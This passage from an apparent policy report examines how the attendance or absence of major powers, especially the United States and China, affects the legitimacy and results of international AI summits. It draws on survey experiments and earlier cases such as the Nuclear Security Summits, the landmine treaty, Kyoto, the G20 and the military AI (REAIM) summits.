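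In their 2019 framework, Jonas Tallberg and Michael Zürn define perceived legitimacy as the belief that a body exercises its authority appropriately. This belief can rise or fall with the body's authority, procedures and results, and with what supporters and critics say about it. Scholars in this tradition usually expect people to demand more of a body as it becomes more powerful.

People may tolerate a summit's poor guest list because the summit has no power to command, so nothing it decides can hurt them. But a summit has no treaty or permanent budget to keep it going if governments stop believing in it. Criticism may therefore harm it more than it would harm the IMF, and that criticism can come from a government that attends, as it did in Michael Kratsios's speech in New Delhi.

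### Four ways attendance could matter

Attendance may affect a summit's legitimacy through consent. A summit's text describes what governments, or the companies they regulate, should do. It is fair to hold a government to that text only if the government agreed to it, which requires taking part in the talks or at least endorsing the result. Once a government has agreed, others can object if it does the opposite of what the text describes.

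A government can consent to a summit's declaration without sending its leader or even a delegation, as New Zealand did when it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration after the summit. A government that refuses to endorse a declaration does withhold its consent, but a voluntary declaration requires so little of governments that they have little to consent to.

Attendance could also affect what a summit achieves. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and only their own governments can regulate them at home. If either government rejects a summit's text, its developers have less reason to follow it. The summit then achieves less and loses legitimacy with people who judge it by its results.

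Some safety measures can go ahead without a government's cooperation. Sixteen companies made safety commitments at Seoul, and the European Union can set conditions for selling AI in its market. Attendance also doesn't guarantee support. The United States attended the Paris summit but refused to endorse its declaration. Even a government that does endorse a text commits to nothing specific if the text contains no specific promises.

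Imitation is another link between attendance and legitimacy. When a powerful government sends someone junior, others take this as a sign that the meeting is unimportant and send junior people too. Leaders then have fewer counterparts to meet, journalists have less to report, and the next host finds it harder to attract anyone. This is the only one of the four links in which the harm comes from rank itself, because other governments can see a delegation's rank immediately, while its instructions are private.

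The New Delhi summit counts against the imitation argument, since about 20 leaders came even though the American and Chinese delegations were junior. Inken von Borzyskowski studied withdrawals across 532 formal international organisations from 1909 onwards and found that they generally did not lead to an organisation's death, although a founding member's exit could speed it. The exit of an economically powerful state seemed to help organisations survive, often because they reformed or the state came back.

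The United States and China resemble founders because they attended the first AI summit, and economically powerful members because they have the two largest economies. The findings for these two groups are opposite. An organisation also has staff and a budget it can use to reform itself, while a summit series depends on the next host.

Finally, attendance affects legitimacy through representation. AI affects people in countries that build no frontier models, for example by changing their jobs or exposing their hospitals to cyberattacks. Their interests may differ from those of the countries that build the models. If nobody at the summit speaks for them, they have little reason to accept the result, and negotiators are likely to overlook their interests.

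This argument is weak because it assumes that governments speak for their people. Buchanan and Keohane rely partly on independent organisations to bring in neglected interests, because not everyone affected by an international body lives in a democracy. A Kenyan research group with access to the draft might do more for Kenyan workers than a president's ten-minute speech. The absence of Xi or Trump hardly matters for representation, except to people in China and the United States.

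### Why no guest list satisfies all four

The attendance that helps a summit deliver results may make it less representative. If only the United States and China met, an agreement could cover most frontier development, because they had 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025. But they are two of the UN's 193 member states, and about four-fifths of the world's people live elsewhere. If only the other 191 states met, the summit would include 99% of member states but only the remaining 10% of that computing power.

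A small meeting is usually better for consent too, as long as the rules concern only the few countries that build frontier models. If governments wanted rules on how police forces or employers everywhere may use AI, they would need a large meeting to get consent. For imitation, the best meeting is whichever one leaders regard as important, which could be a small, exclusive one or a crowded summit with 20 presidents.

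The texts so far are consistent with a trade-off between how many countries endorse a text and how much it says. Twenty-seven countries endorsed the Seoul statement, which includes risk thresholds, while more than three times as many endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which never mentions risk. Each additional government may object to a passage, but the number of governments isn't the only explanation, because India also wanted a different kind of summit.

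A small summit can benefit countries that don't attend. If the United States and China accept limits on dangerous models, people in Ghana are safer whether or not their government took part. Small states may also want powerful states to attend for their own protection. Buchanan and Keohane think weak states generally have more to fear from what powerful states do outside institutions than from their dominance inside them.

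But two governments negotiating alone could also agree on something that suits them and harms everyone else, such as limits on who may build advanced models. Governments left out of the talks could not object before the deal was done. Results therefore cannot simply replace representation, because someone has to decide what counts as a good result.

Buchanan and Keohane favour a very strong presumption of transparency, but they cite research by David Stasavage showing that negotiators who bargain in public are tempted to posture, which raises the risk of failure. Leaders face this temptation more than officials do because more people are watching them. A president's attendance might therefore make a summit look more important but make an ambitious text harder to agree on.

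Hosts can try to avoid the conflict by holding a small meeting inside a large one, as Britain did at Bletchley Park. This probably helped the smaller group agree on testing models. It also meant that China and most of the other governments had no reason to see the testing plan as their own.

### What survey experiments have found

Researchers have tested some of these ideas by randomly assigning people to read different descriptions of an international body, then comparing their opinions of it. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would normally produce can be attributed to the descriptions.

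Dellmuth and colleagues ran the broadest of these experiments in late 2016, with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Respondents read a short statement, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, and then rated their confidence in the body from 0 to 10. A control group gave a rating without reading a statement. The researchers did this for the UN's work on security, its work on climate change, and the IMF. The table shows the average rise in confidence across the three cases.

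| What the statement described | Quality it represented | Rise in confidence (0 to 10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | Democratic performance | 0.528 |
| Efficient decision-making | Technocratic procedure | 0.460 |
| Open decision-making | Democratic procedure | 0.425 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | Fair performance | 0.383 |
| Effective problem-solving | Technocratic performance | 0.368 |
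| Equal say in decisions | Fair procedure | 0.256 |

All six effects were statistically significant. The largest changed confidence by about a twentieth of the scale, roughly the difference between the control group's confidence in the Security Council and in the IMF. Dellmuth and colleagues consider an effect of this size important because a single sentence produced it, whereas people outside an experiment hear about an institution repeatedly.

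An equal say in decisions, the feature closest to the argument from representation, had the smallest effect, and the effect was not significant for security, climate or the IMF taken separately. The public may therefore not care about representation as much as diplomats and scholars do.

The climate results may be the best guide to the AI summits, since UN climate meetings also have little power over governments. None of the six statements had a significant effect in the climate case, compared with two for security and five for the IMF. One explanation Dellmuth and colleagues offer is that people demand more of powerful bodies. If so, the public may not care much how an AI summit works or who attends.

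They also suggest that people already knew more about the UN's climate work, so one more fact changed few minds. If so, a new fact would change more minds about the AI summits, which most people know little about. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, and the groups for each field were small enough that it could have missed modest effects.

Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017), in *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding*, tested authority directly. They described a "Global Climate Conference" to 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States. In these descriptions, the conference decided by either consensus or majority vote, and its decisions took effect either automatically or only after the national legislature approved them. The weakest version, consensus with legislative approval, was the closest to real climate talks, and the strongest was majority voting with automatic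 effect.

Respondents generally understood that the stronger versions gave their country less control. But the stronger versions did not make them significantly more or less likely to agree that the conference served an important role in society. The 95% confidence intervals for the difference between the weakest and strongest versions included zero in both countries, but each was 18 percentage points wide, so the study does not rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

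People with a strong interest in international politics did consider the more powerful conference more legitimate. The AI summits' audience consists largely of such people. If they think the same way about AI, the summits may lose more respect for lacking authority than for a president's absence.

Anderson and colleagues also question the usual way of measuring legitimacy. Dellmuth and colleagues asked about "confidence", but a person could be confident that Stalin's regime would carry out its duties without thinking it used its power appropriately. Anderson and colleagues instead asked whether the conference served an important role and whether it should continue to make decisions, so the two studies' results are not directly comparable.

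Other experiments suggest that leadership by a great power can make an international body seem less legitimate. *China's Leadership of IOs* (Arias and Hulvey, 2024) found that Chinese leadership of the UN lowered its legitimacy in the eyes of people in Brazil and France. American leadership lowered it too, which Arias and Hulvey had not expected. They interpret this as a general concern about control by great powers. Brutger's *At What Cost?*, which surveyed Americans, found that liberals disliked American dominance of international organisations because it made the organisations seem less fair.

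Rivalry may make this worse. Xiaojun Li argues that a body can lose legitimacy in the United States when someone from a rival superpower makes its key decisions. Li tested this by varying the nationality of an International Court of Justice judge who cast a tie-breaking vote against the United States.

Leading a body is very different from attending a meeting, so these experiments do not show that a summit is better off without the powers. But they suggest that a country could also damage a summit's reputation by dominating it, not only by staying away.

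Research on withdrawal from agreements is more relevant to absence from summits. Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* describes experiments in the United States and Argentina in which signals that the government would leave the Paris climate agreement weakened public support for it, especially among the leader's supporters. This is some evidence of imitation within a country, but not between governments. Leaving a treaty is also a much clearer signal than sending a vice minister to a conference.

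When the United States withdraws from international institutions, citizens of other democracies might want their governments to do more to make up for it, or they might follow the American example and support cooperation less. Heermann, Baute and colleagues set out these competing predictions in *Compensation or Contagion?* and surveyed 8,000 people in Canada, France, Germany and Japan in December 2025. They varied the policy area, how much American money an organisation lost and whether other countries responded together. Their conference abstract does not report which prediction did better.

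None of these experiments varied the rank of a delegate, and none concerned an AI summit. In a simple test of rank, researchers could describe the same summit to everyone, but tell some people that China sent its president, others that it sent a vice minister, and the rest that it sent nobody. If rank changed confidence by 0.25 points, about as much as an equal say did, and answers had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the researchers would need roughly 1,600 people for each version to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

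It may also be better to ask officials, executives and researchers about a summit's legitimacy than to ask the public, because they decide whether to attend the next summit and whether to act on its text. Few voters could say who represented China in New Delhi. In *Explaining elite perceptions of legitimacy in global governance*, Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg (2021) surveyed 860 such elites about three international organisations between 2017 and 2019, and noted that little was known about elite opinion. A similar survey about the AI summits would probably be more useful than another survey of the public.

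### The absent government's own standing

Attendance can change how people see the attending government as well as the summit, and the two effects can differ. Arias and Hulvey found that Chinese leadership improved China's reputation but lowered the UN's legitimacy. If attendance works like leadership, a prominent role at an AI summit could improve China's reputation without making the summit more legitimate.

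The gain from China's attendance depends on the audience. In *How China's Multilateral Engagement Shapes Threat Perception Amid Rising Authoritarianism*, Han, Han and Zhang (2025) found that Americans who read a report on China's contributions to international organisations saw China as less threatening. The effect disappeared when they also watched a video about China's authoritarianism. China's attendance may therefore impress governments in Africa or Latin America that want its help more than it impresses Americans who already distrust it.

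An absent power may also lose influence. *Five Questions on America’s Withdrawal from International Organizations*, an interview from IGCC, a University of California institute, argues that American money and staff give the United States a say over rules, agendas and procedures. At an AI summit, a government loses most of that say only if its officials stay away as well as its leader.

A country loses less by skipping a meeting of an established organisation than by skipping a summit. *Will China Fill the UN Leadership Gap?* (Kuo, 2026) discusses reports that Xi would not address the UN General Assembly ahead of a meeting with Trump in Washington. China's seat and vote at the UN do not depend on who gives its speech. A summit series has no seats or votes, so a government that wants to be seen taking part has to send people each time.

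States can even gain influence by staying away. Good Authority's *Trump plans to pull the U.S. out of dozens of organizations* cites a book by von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas on how powerful states have long used withdrawal, or the threat of it, to pressure organisations and their other members. A summit host who weakens a text to win American or Chinese endorsement may gain legitimacy from broader consent but lose some from poorer results.

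## What happened when major powers stayed out of earlier summits and treaties?

Over the past 30 years, governments have gone ahead without the United States, Russia or China on nuclear security, landmines, the internet, climate change and the world economy. In each case the remaining governments still agreed on a text, but they were less successful at changing what countries did. The missing power came back in only some cases.

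### Russia and the last Nuclear Security Summit

President Obama started the Nuclear Security Summits to keep terrorists from obtaining material for a nuclear bomb. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. Of the five cases, these summits most resemble the AI summits, because different countries hosted them, sherpas prepared the texts and the promises were voluntary.

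The early nuclear security summits were productive. Besides agreeing a communiqué, governments could join smaller groups to make extra pledges, called "gift baskets", that did not need everyone's approval. According to Kile, in *International cooperation to enhance nuclear security*, by 2016 countries had removed highly enriched uranium and plutonium from more than 50 facilities in 30 states, enough for over 150 weapons. The Arms Control Association (2016), an American research group, noted that Russia had taken uranium back from 14 countries.

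In October 2014 Russia told the United States that it would not help prepare the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit. It argued that the summits had "nearly exhausted their agenda" and that small, arbitrarily chosen working groups were writing guidelines for bodies such as the UN and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to *Russia Skips Summit Planning Meeting* (Reif and Horner, 2014). *Summit Looks Ahead Amid Concerns* (Reif and Horner, 2016) reports that President Putin later said the organisers had invited Russia to help draft only one of the five action plans.

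Russia might have left even if it had been given a larger role in the drafting. Some other governments also objected to the process, but they stayed and argued about it. Russia's military intervention in Ukraine had caused its relations with the United States to collapse earlier in 2014. Kenneth Luongo, a former American official, told Reif and Horner that Russia had been winding down nuclear cooperation since 2013.

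The other 52 countries came to Washington in 2016, 35 of them represented by a head of state or government. They adopted a communiqué by consensus, along with action plans containing 137 commitments that countries would carry out "on a voluntary basis", according to the White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Communiqué* (2016). China and India joined a pledge, which Russia had declined to support in 2014, to follow IAEA guidance. A week after the summit, Nicaragua ratified a stronger treaty on protecting civilian nuclear material, giving it enough ratifications to enter into force.

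Russia's absence did not prevent agreement, though Matthew Bunn of Harvard complained that the communiqué contained no firm new commitments. The more serious problem was that Russia held more nuclear material than any other country. International standards for protecting weapons-usable material cover only civilian stocks. Kile cites an estimate that civilian stocks made up about 300 of the world's roughly 1,800 tonnes, or 17%. The rest was military, and the nuclear powers refused to put it under outside rules. Protecting Russia's military share therefore depended on Russian and American officials working together directly.

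Most of that work ended. In December 2014 Russia refused further American help in protecting its largest stockpiles, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Alliance* (2015). The US Congress voted that month to withhold $92.3 million intended for such work in Russia, the Arms Control Association reported. In October 2016 Russia suspended a nuclear research agreement and ended joint work on converting research reactors, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia suspends cooperation agreement with the United States* (2016). The boycott and the end of this cooperation probably had the same cause, so Russia's attendance at one more summit would not have saved it.

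Russia kept some official contact with other countries on nuclear security. It remained co-chair, with the United States, of an 89-country initiative against nuclear terrorism until its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The initiative then paused, and its American-backed successor does not include Russia, China or India, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *5 Data Points You Should Know from the 2026 NTI Index* (2026). Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, still took part in the IAEA's 2024 nuclear security conference, according to Atom Media's *Rosatom participated in ICONS 2024 Conference organised by IAEA*. Iran, which attended, blocked the conference from adopting a ministerial declaration, according to Davenport's *States Discuss Nuclear Security at IAEA* (2024).

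Nuclear security improved substantially between 2012 and 2018 before progress slowed. Neakrase, who worked on the Nuclear Threat Initiative's index of nuclear security, links the slowdown to the end of the summits. But the January 2016 index had already found no improvement since 2014 in core measures such as guarding sites and tracking material, so the end of the summits cannot fully explain the slowdown. The *2026 NTI Nuclear Security Index* found that Russia and the United States held 79% of weapons-usable material and had both suspended international cooperation. Twelve other countries were taking the lead, but they cannot secure Russian or American stockpiles.

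### The landmine ban and its recent losses

In 1997 Canada led a group of governments that wanted a complete ban on antipersonnel landmines. They negotiated outside the UN's disarmament conference, where any member could have blocked a treaty. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, where it relied on mines to slow a North Korean invasion. The organisers refused, choosing a strict treaty over American membership. Russia and China stayed out too.

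The landmine treaty took effect in March 1999, 15 months after it opened for signature in Ottawa. More than 160 countries eventually joined, according to Counter-IED Report's *Poland and Baltic states want to exit landmine treaty*.

In *Norms without the great powers*, the political scientist Adam Bower uses this treaty to argue that rules can take hold without the strongest states. He says a treaty creates an expectation about acceptable behaviour, and because states deal with each other through other laws, organisations and alliances, that expectation puts social pressure on countries that never joined. They have to justify using a weapon that most governments have given up. Bower finds that behaviour changed widely among members, without a leading state to enforce the rules, and to some extent among non-members, including the United States.

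American practice gives him some support. The United States has barely used antipersonnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991, and in 2014 it limited their possible use to Korea. But it might have used fewer mines anyway, since they are little use to an army that moves quickly and has precise weapons. Many treaty members also gave up a weapon they had no plans to use. The treaty's influence is hard to separate from these reasons, especially since American policy has kept changing. Trump loosened the limits in 2020. Biden restored them in 2022, then agreed in November 2024 to send mines to Ukraine.

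Bower recognises limits to the pressure. According to E-International Relations' *Review* of his book, the choice is often between strong rules with incomplete membership and weaker rules that include concessions to everyone. The reviewer adds that some non-members support an eventual ban, while others use alternative legal frameworks to narrow it. China, Russia and the United States, for example, all belong to a UN protocol that restricts these mines without banning them.

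The consequences of Russia's absence from the Mine Ban Treaty became clearer much later. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the treaty. Lithuania's Ministry of National Defence explained that military threats to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown. Finland followed. According to MAG, a mine-clearance charity, the Baltic states' withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, with Finland's due on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest exit from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

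The five countries withdrawing from the Mine Ban Treaty are only about 3% of its membership, but all five border Russia. They had accepted a restriction that Russia had not, and after the invasion of Ukraine their governments no longer thought this was safe. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) argues that the withdrawals unnecessarily put civilians at risk. Whether or not that is right, the withdrawals show that pressure on an absent power can weaken while that power becomes a greater threat to its neighbours.

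Landmines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The total is poor evidence of the effect of European withdrawals from the treaty, because none took effect until the last days of that year and not all the casualties were from mines. Myanmar and Syria accounted for half of the total, with 1,891 and 1,602 casualties, based on figures in the Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Clearance under the treaty continued, with teams destroying 115,000 mines and clearing 163 square kilometres in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

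### The Dubai conference and the Paris Call

The United States sent a full delegation to the Dubai conference of December 2012 but refused to sign the revised treaty. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, had convened the conference to revise a 1988 treaty on international telephone and data services. Delegations came from 151 countries and included almost 70 ministers, deputy ministers and ambassadors, according to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai*.

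The dispute was about how far the treaty should extend to the internet. Fierce Network's *U.S. refuses to sign WCIT-12 treaty* reports that Ambassador Terry Kramer, who led the American delegation, objected to provisions on spam, cybersecurity and internet governance. The United States feared that these would give governments more control over what people could do online. Russia and China supported the revisions, according to DW. Delegates also discussed many less political subjects, such as mobile roaming charges and fraud, according to Pepper and Sharp of Cisco, an American network equipment company.

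A vote on countries' access to networks ended any hope of broad agreement. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the treaty, 89 did and 55 did not, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WCIT Split After Split Vote On Internet Governance Resolution* (2012). Some of the 55 wanted to consult their governments first rather than reject the text outright. The non-signatories included the United States, Japan and the EU countries, but also Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia.

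A majority could outvote the United States but could not bind it to the new rules. Countries that refused to sign could keep to the 1988 rules, so the ITU ended up with two versions of the same treaty. Operators on both sides kept their telephone networks connected for commercial reasons. The new rules have had little visible effect on how the internet works.

The United States never accepted the ITU's 2012 treaty but remained a member. In 2022 the members elected an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, as secretary-general over a Russian candidate. A country that refused a summit series' agreements would find it much harder to keep its place in the series.

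President Macron took a different approach with the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, launched in November 2018. It is a short, voluntary list of principles, such as protecting elections from hackers, that governments, companies and other organisations can endorse at any time. About 50 governments endorsed it at the launch. The United States, Russia and China did not, although Microsoft, Google and other American companies did.

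Three years later, in November 2021, Vice President Harris announced in Paris that the United States would join. The text had not changed and the list of signatories was still open, so the new Biden administration could endorse it without further negotiations. Keeping a declaration open makes it easier for a government that stayed out to join later.

Joining was also easy because the principles required so little. Endorsing them created no new legal duty for American intelligence agencies or companies, and it did not bring in Russia or China, whose hackers the American government regarded as among the most dangerous. The Paris Call shows that a power that stayed out of a voluntary text can join it later, but this mattered less than joining the landmine treaty would have.

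### Kyoto, COP30 and the case for clubs

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets for industrialised countries. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any such treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. President Clinton's government signed it anyway but never asked the Senate to ratify it, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

The protocol could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36%, which left the other industrialised countries with about 64%. Russia accounted for 17%, so without the United States, the protocol could not take effect unless Russia ratified it.

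When a country stays out of a treaty, the remaining countries can gain power, and Russia used its position well in the case of the Kyoto Protocol. In 2001 negotiators roughly doubled the credit Russia could claim for its forests. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization, and Russia ratified the protocol that November. The protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after governments had adopted it.

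The 36 countries that took part throughout the Kyoto Protocol's first period, from 2008 to 2012, all met their targets, although nine needed credits from elsewhere to do so. Much of the group's reduction came from the collapse of heavy industry in former communist countries, most of which happened before the protocol. The protocol covered too few of the world's emissions to stop global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels from rising by about half between 1990 and 2012. Much of the increase came from China, which had no target.

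The American absence also gave other countries a reason to leave. Canada withdrew in 2011, arguing that Kyoto could not work without the United States and China, the two largest emitters. This is one of the clearest examples of one government imitating another, although Canada was also going to miss its target by a wide margin.

The United States came back through a new agreement, the Paris Agreement of 2015. It lets each country choose its own emissions target, which allowed President Obama to join without a Senate vote. Getting the United States to join meant accepting a treaty that does not require any country to meet its target. Even so, the United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026.

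The United States was withdrawing from the Paris Agreement for the second time when COP30, the UN climate conference, met in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, and the Trump administration sent no senior representatives. Nearly 200 countries still adopted a text that called for tripling money for adaptation to climate change by 2035. More than 80 countries also wanted a plan to move away from fossil fuels, but the conference did not agree on one. Oil producers that attended opposed the plan, so American absence alone cannot explain the failure to agree.

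David Victor, a political scientist who studies climate policy, draws the opposite lesson from Bower's about who needs to take part. *Making the Idea of Climate Clubs a Reality*, a summary of his work, argues that seeking consensus among all nations sacrificed the ability to work with the most relevant ones. Victor proposes starting with a small group, or "club". *The Case for Climate Clubs* argues for flexible clubs designed to admit more members over time. A club can reward members for joining with benefits such as easier trade or shared technology. Falkner (2015) found growing support for this approach among analysts who doubted that UN talks could produce an effective response.

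Bower and Victor both accept an agreement that many countries have not joined, but they differ on what to give up. The landmine campaigners kept a strict rule and let powerful states leave, while Victor would adjust the agreement to suit the countries that matter most to the outcome. His approach makes sense when those countries cause most of the damage, as with climate change, where an agreement among small, willing countries would have little effect on the atmosphere.

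Victor's argument has its own difficulty, because small groups leave out much of the world's emissions. *Cooperation and discord in global climate policy* (Keohane and Victor, 2016) reports that China produced 23% of the world's net emissions and the United States 12%, so even a perfect agreement between them would leave almost two-thirds uncovered. It concludes that no small group can readily solve the problem by itself and that a climate club therefore has to grow to succeed, though no existing club has yet transformed emissions.

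### The G20 without the United States

The United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg on 22 and 23 November 2025. President Trump had accused South Africa of persecuting its white minority, which the South African government denied. He was also hostile to the summit's themes of solidarity, equality and sustainability, according to the Institute for Security Studies, a South African research organisation.

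*G20 adopts declaration despite US boycott* (Sasipornkarn, 2025) reports that, according to South African officials, Washington had pressed them not to adopt a declaration in its absence. South Africa could have issued a chair's statement instead, recording what governments had and had not agreed. But the summit adopted a 30-page declaration at the start of its first day, although summits usually adopt such texts at the end. A White House official called the process "shameful", according to *G20 nations adopt declaration without US input* (Dawn, 2025).

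Kirton (2025) writes in *The Substantial Performance of the G20's 2025 Johannesburg Summit* that all 20 other members agreed to the declaration. This slightly overstates the support, because Argentina's foreign minister, Pablo Quirno, who represented the country according to the G20 Research Group's list of delegates, told the summit that Argentina could not endorse the text. South Africa went ahead with the declaration and described it as a consensus.

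Leaders of 14 of the G20's 21 members (67%) attended, the lowest share in the group's history. Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin were absent, but China and Russia sent delegations and accepted the declaration. The two leaders' absence had no visible effect on the text, whereas the American boycott meant that officials drafted it without the world's largest economy.

One dispute in Johannesburg was about rank. The United States was to take over the G20 presidency, and the White House offered to send the acting head of its embassy to the handover ceremony. South Africa considered it an insult for President Ramaphosa to hand over to an embassy official, so it refused, preferring no American delegate to one it thought too junior. No AI summit host has ever turned away a delegate over rank.

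The United States took over the G20 presidency on 1 December 2025, days after the summit it had skipped. Trump said he would not invite South Africa to the next summit, and his administration narrowed the agenda to deregulation, energy and technology. According to allAfrica, Ramaphosa had said that the declaration reflected a "renewed commitment to multilateral cooperation". But a voluntary declaration needs someone to follow it up, and the next G20 president was the government that had opposed it. So far, there is little evidence that the text has changed what any member does.

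### What separates the cases

| Case | Missing power | Text agreed? | Did behaviour change? | Did the power come back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Security Summit, 2016 | Russia | Yes, by the other 52 countries | Some civilian progress, less protection work in Russia | No later summit to rejoin |
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | United States, Russia, China | Yes, more than 160 members at its peak | Yes among members, partly among others | No, and five European members left |
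| Dubai telecommunications treaty, 2012 | United States and others attended but did not sign | Yes, 89 signatures | Little visible change | Not to the text, but the US stayed in the ITU |
| Paris Call, 2018 | United States, Russia, China | Yes, about 50 governments at first | Little visible change | US yes, in 2021; Russia and China no |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | United States | Yes, in force from 2005 | Members met targets, global emissions rose | Not to Kyoto; it later joined, left, rejoined and left the Paris Agreement |
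| COP30, 2025 | United States | Yes, by nearly 200 countries | Too early to tell | No |
| G20 Johannesburg, 2025 | United States | Yes, with Argentina objecting | Little sign so far | Yes, as the next president |

Agreement on a text is a poor test of whether an absence mattered, because the other countries may find it easier to agree when a powerful opponent stays away.

It is more informative to look at how much of the problem the missing country controls. Russia controlled the largest stock of nuclear material, and nobody else could secure it. The United States produced too much of the industrialised world's carbon dioxide for Kyoto to succeed easily without it. But each government controlled its own landmines. If Mozambique stopped laying mines and cleared the ones it had, its people were safer whatever the United States did.

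The landmine treaty succeeded largely because countries could benefit from acting alone. Countries have much less reason to cut emissions alone, because each pays for its own cuts while the climate benefit spreads around the world. Whether a country can safely act alone may also change. Earlier Polish governments thought Poland could safely give up mines, but a later one disagreed when a Russian army was at war next door.

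The harm from a power's absence from a summit depends on whether its officials keep working with those of other countries. Russian and American experts kept returning uranium from other countries after Russia announced its boycott, and the United States kept working inside the ITU after Dubai. Where such contacts survive, a government can return to a subject without starting over. Once the United States and Russia had ended most of their direct work on protecting nuclear stockpiles, a communiqué from 52 other countries could not replace it.

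A missing power's return usually depended on politics at home. New presidents brought the United States into the Paris Call and back into the Paris Agreement, and the rotation of the G20 presidency gave Trump a reason to take part again. Organisers made it easier to return by leaving a text open or weakening its demands, but they had little control over the timing.

These conclusions rest on a few cases, all of which produced a text. They leave out negotiations that governments abandoned or never started because a major power would not take part. Absence therefore probably does more harm than these cases suggest.

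### Where the comparison with AI fails

Frontier AI is at least as concentrated in two countries as nuclear material is, so Victor's approach suits AI better than Bower's does. Victor's approach also suits AI better than it suits climate change.

Private companies own most of the leading American AI systems, while governments controlled the military nuclear stockpiles. Companies can make commitments when their government refuses, as they did in the Paris Call. They can also abandon a voluntary promise without their government breaking a commitment.

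Nuclear material can also be counted, guarded and shipped back to the country it came from. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall the copies. Fifty countries could reduce nuclear risk by giving up their uranium even while Russia stayed away, because each kilogram removed left less for terrorists to steal. If the same countries promised not to release dangerous models, but one absent country let a company publish such a model, people everywhere could use it.

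The rules that Bower studied were also unusually easy to understand. A government either lays antipersonnel mines or it doesn't, and the victims make violations visible. But outsiders often can't tell whether an AI developer has tested a model properly, and the summits' texts rarely say what proper testing requires. Social pressure is much weaker when nobody can agree on what breaks the rule.

Earlier treaties also had more time to gain influence. Kyoto took seven years to come into force, and the landmine treaty's influence on non-members developed over decades, during which landmines changed little. AI developers may release several generations of models between one summit and the next, so an absent government that returns after three years, as the United States did to the Paris Call, may find that the text describes systems nobody uses any more.

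The AI summits' problem is also milder than most of these absences, because the United States and China have both kept sending delegations. The closest match is Xi's absence from Johannesburg, where his government sent someone else and accepted the text. Russia's 2016 boycott would be a fair comparison if American or Chinese officials stopped attending the AI summits and also stopped sharing information about dangerous models and speaking to their counterparts between meetings.

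## What happened at the military AI summits when the United States and China did not sign?

The closest test within AI is a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands held the first in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. South Korea held the second in Seoul in September 2024, and Spain the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Like the main AI summits, they bring governments together with companies and researchers and end with a legally non-binding text. But in A Coruña neither the United States nor China endorsed the text, which has never happened at the main summits.

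| Summit | Governments present | Governments endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 80 | 57 to just over 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 96 | 61 | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 | 35 on the day, 45 later | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

China endorsed the Hague text, although *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) implies that it did not. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) lists China among the endorsers, and Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported at the time that both the United States and China had signed.

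The Dutch list has 57 names, although Foreign Minister Hoekstra announced more than 60 in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* (2023). Courthouse News reported that another 20 governments attended without signing. Lee's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military* counted 96 governments at the Seoul summit, including China's. The South Korean Foreign Ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) gives 61 endorsements, and AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) confirms that China did not endorse.

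About 71% of the governments in The Hague endorsed the summit's text, compared with 64% in Seoul and 41% on the day in A Coruña. More governments endorsed the A Coruña text afterwards. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, reports 40 endorsements three weeks after the summit, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45.

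Thirty-three countries are on both the Dutch and Spanish lists. Twelve are only on the Spanish list, including Ukraine, Pakistan and Kenya. Twenty-four are only on the Dutch list, and the United States and China are just two of them. The other 22 include Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Qatar and Malaysia, though some of them may not have sent anyone to A Coruña.

### More detail, weaker limits

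| Text | Human control | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague | Governments will work to ensure that "humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" | Not mentioned |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul | Responsibility "can never be transferred to machines", and human involvement includes "human judgement and control over the use of force" | It is especially important to "maintain human control and involvement" in every action that is critical to making or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons |
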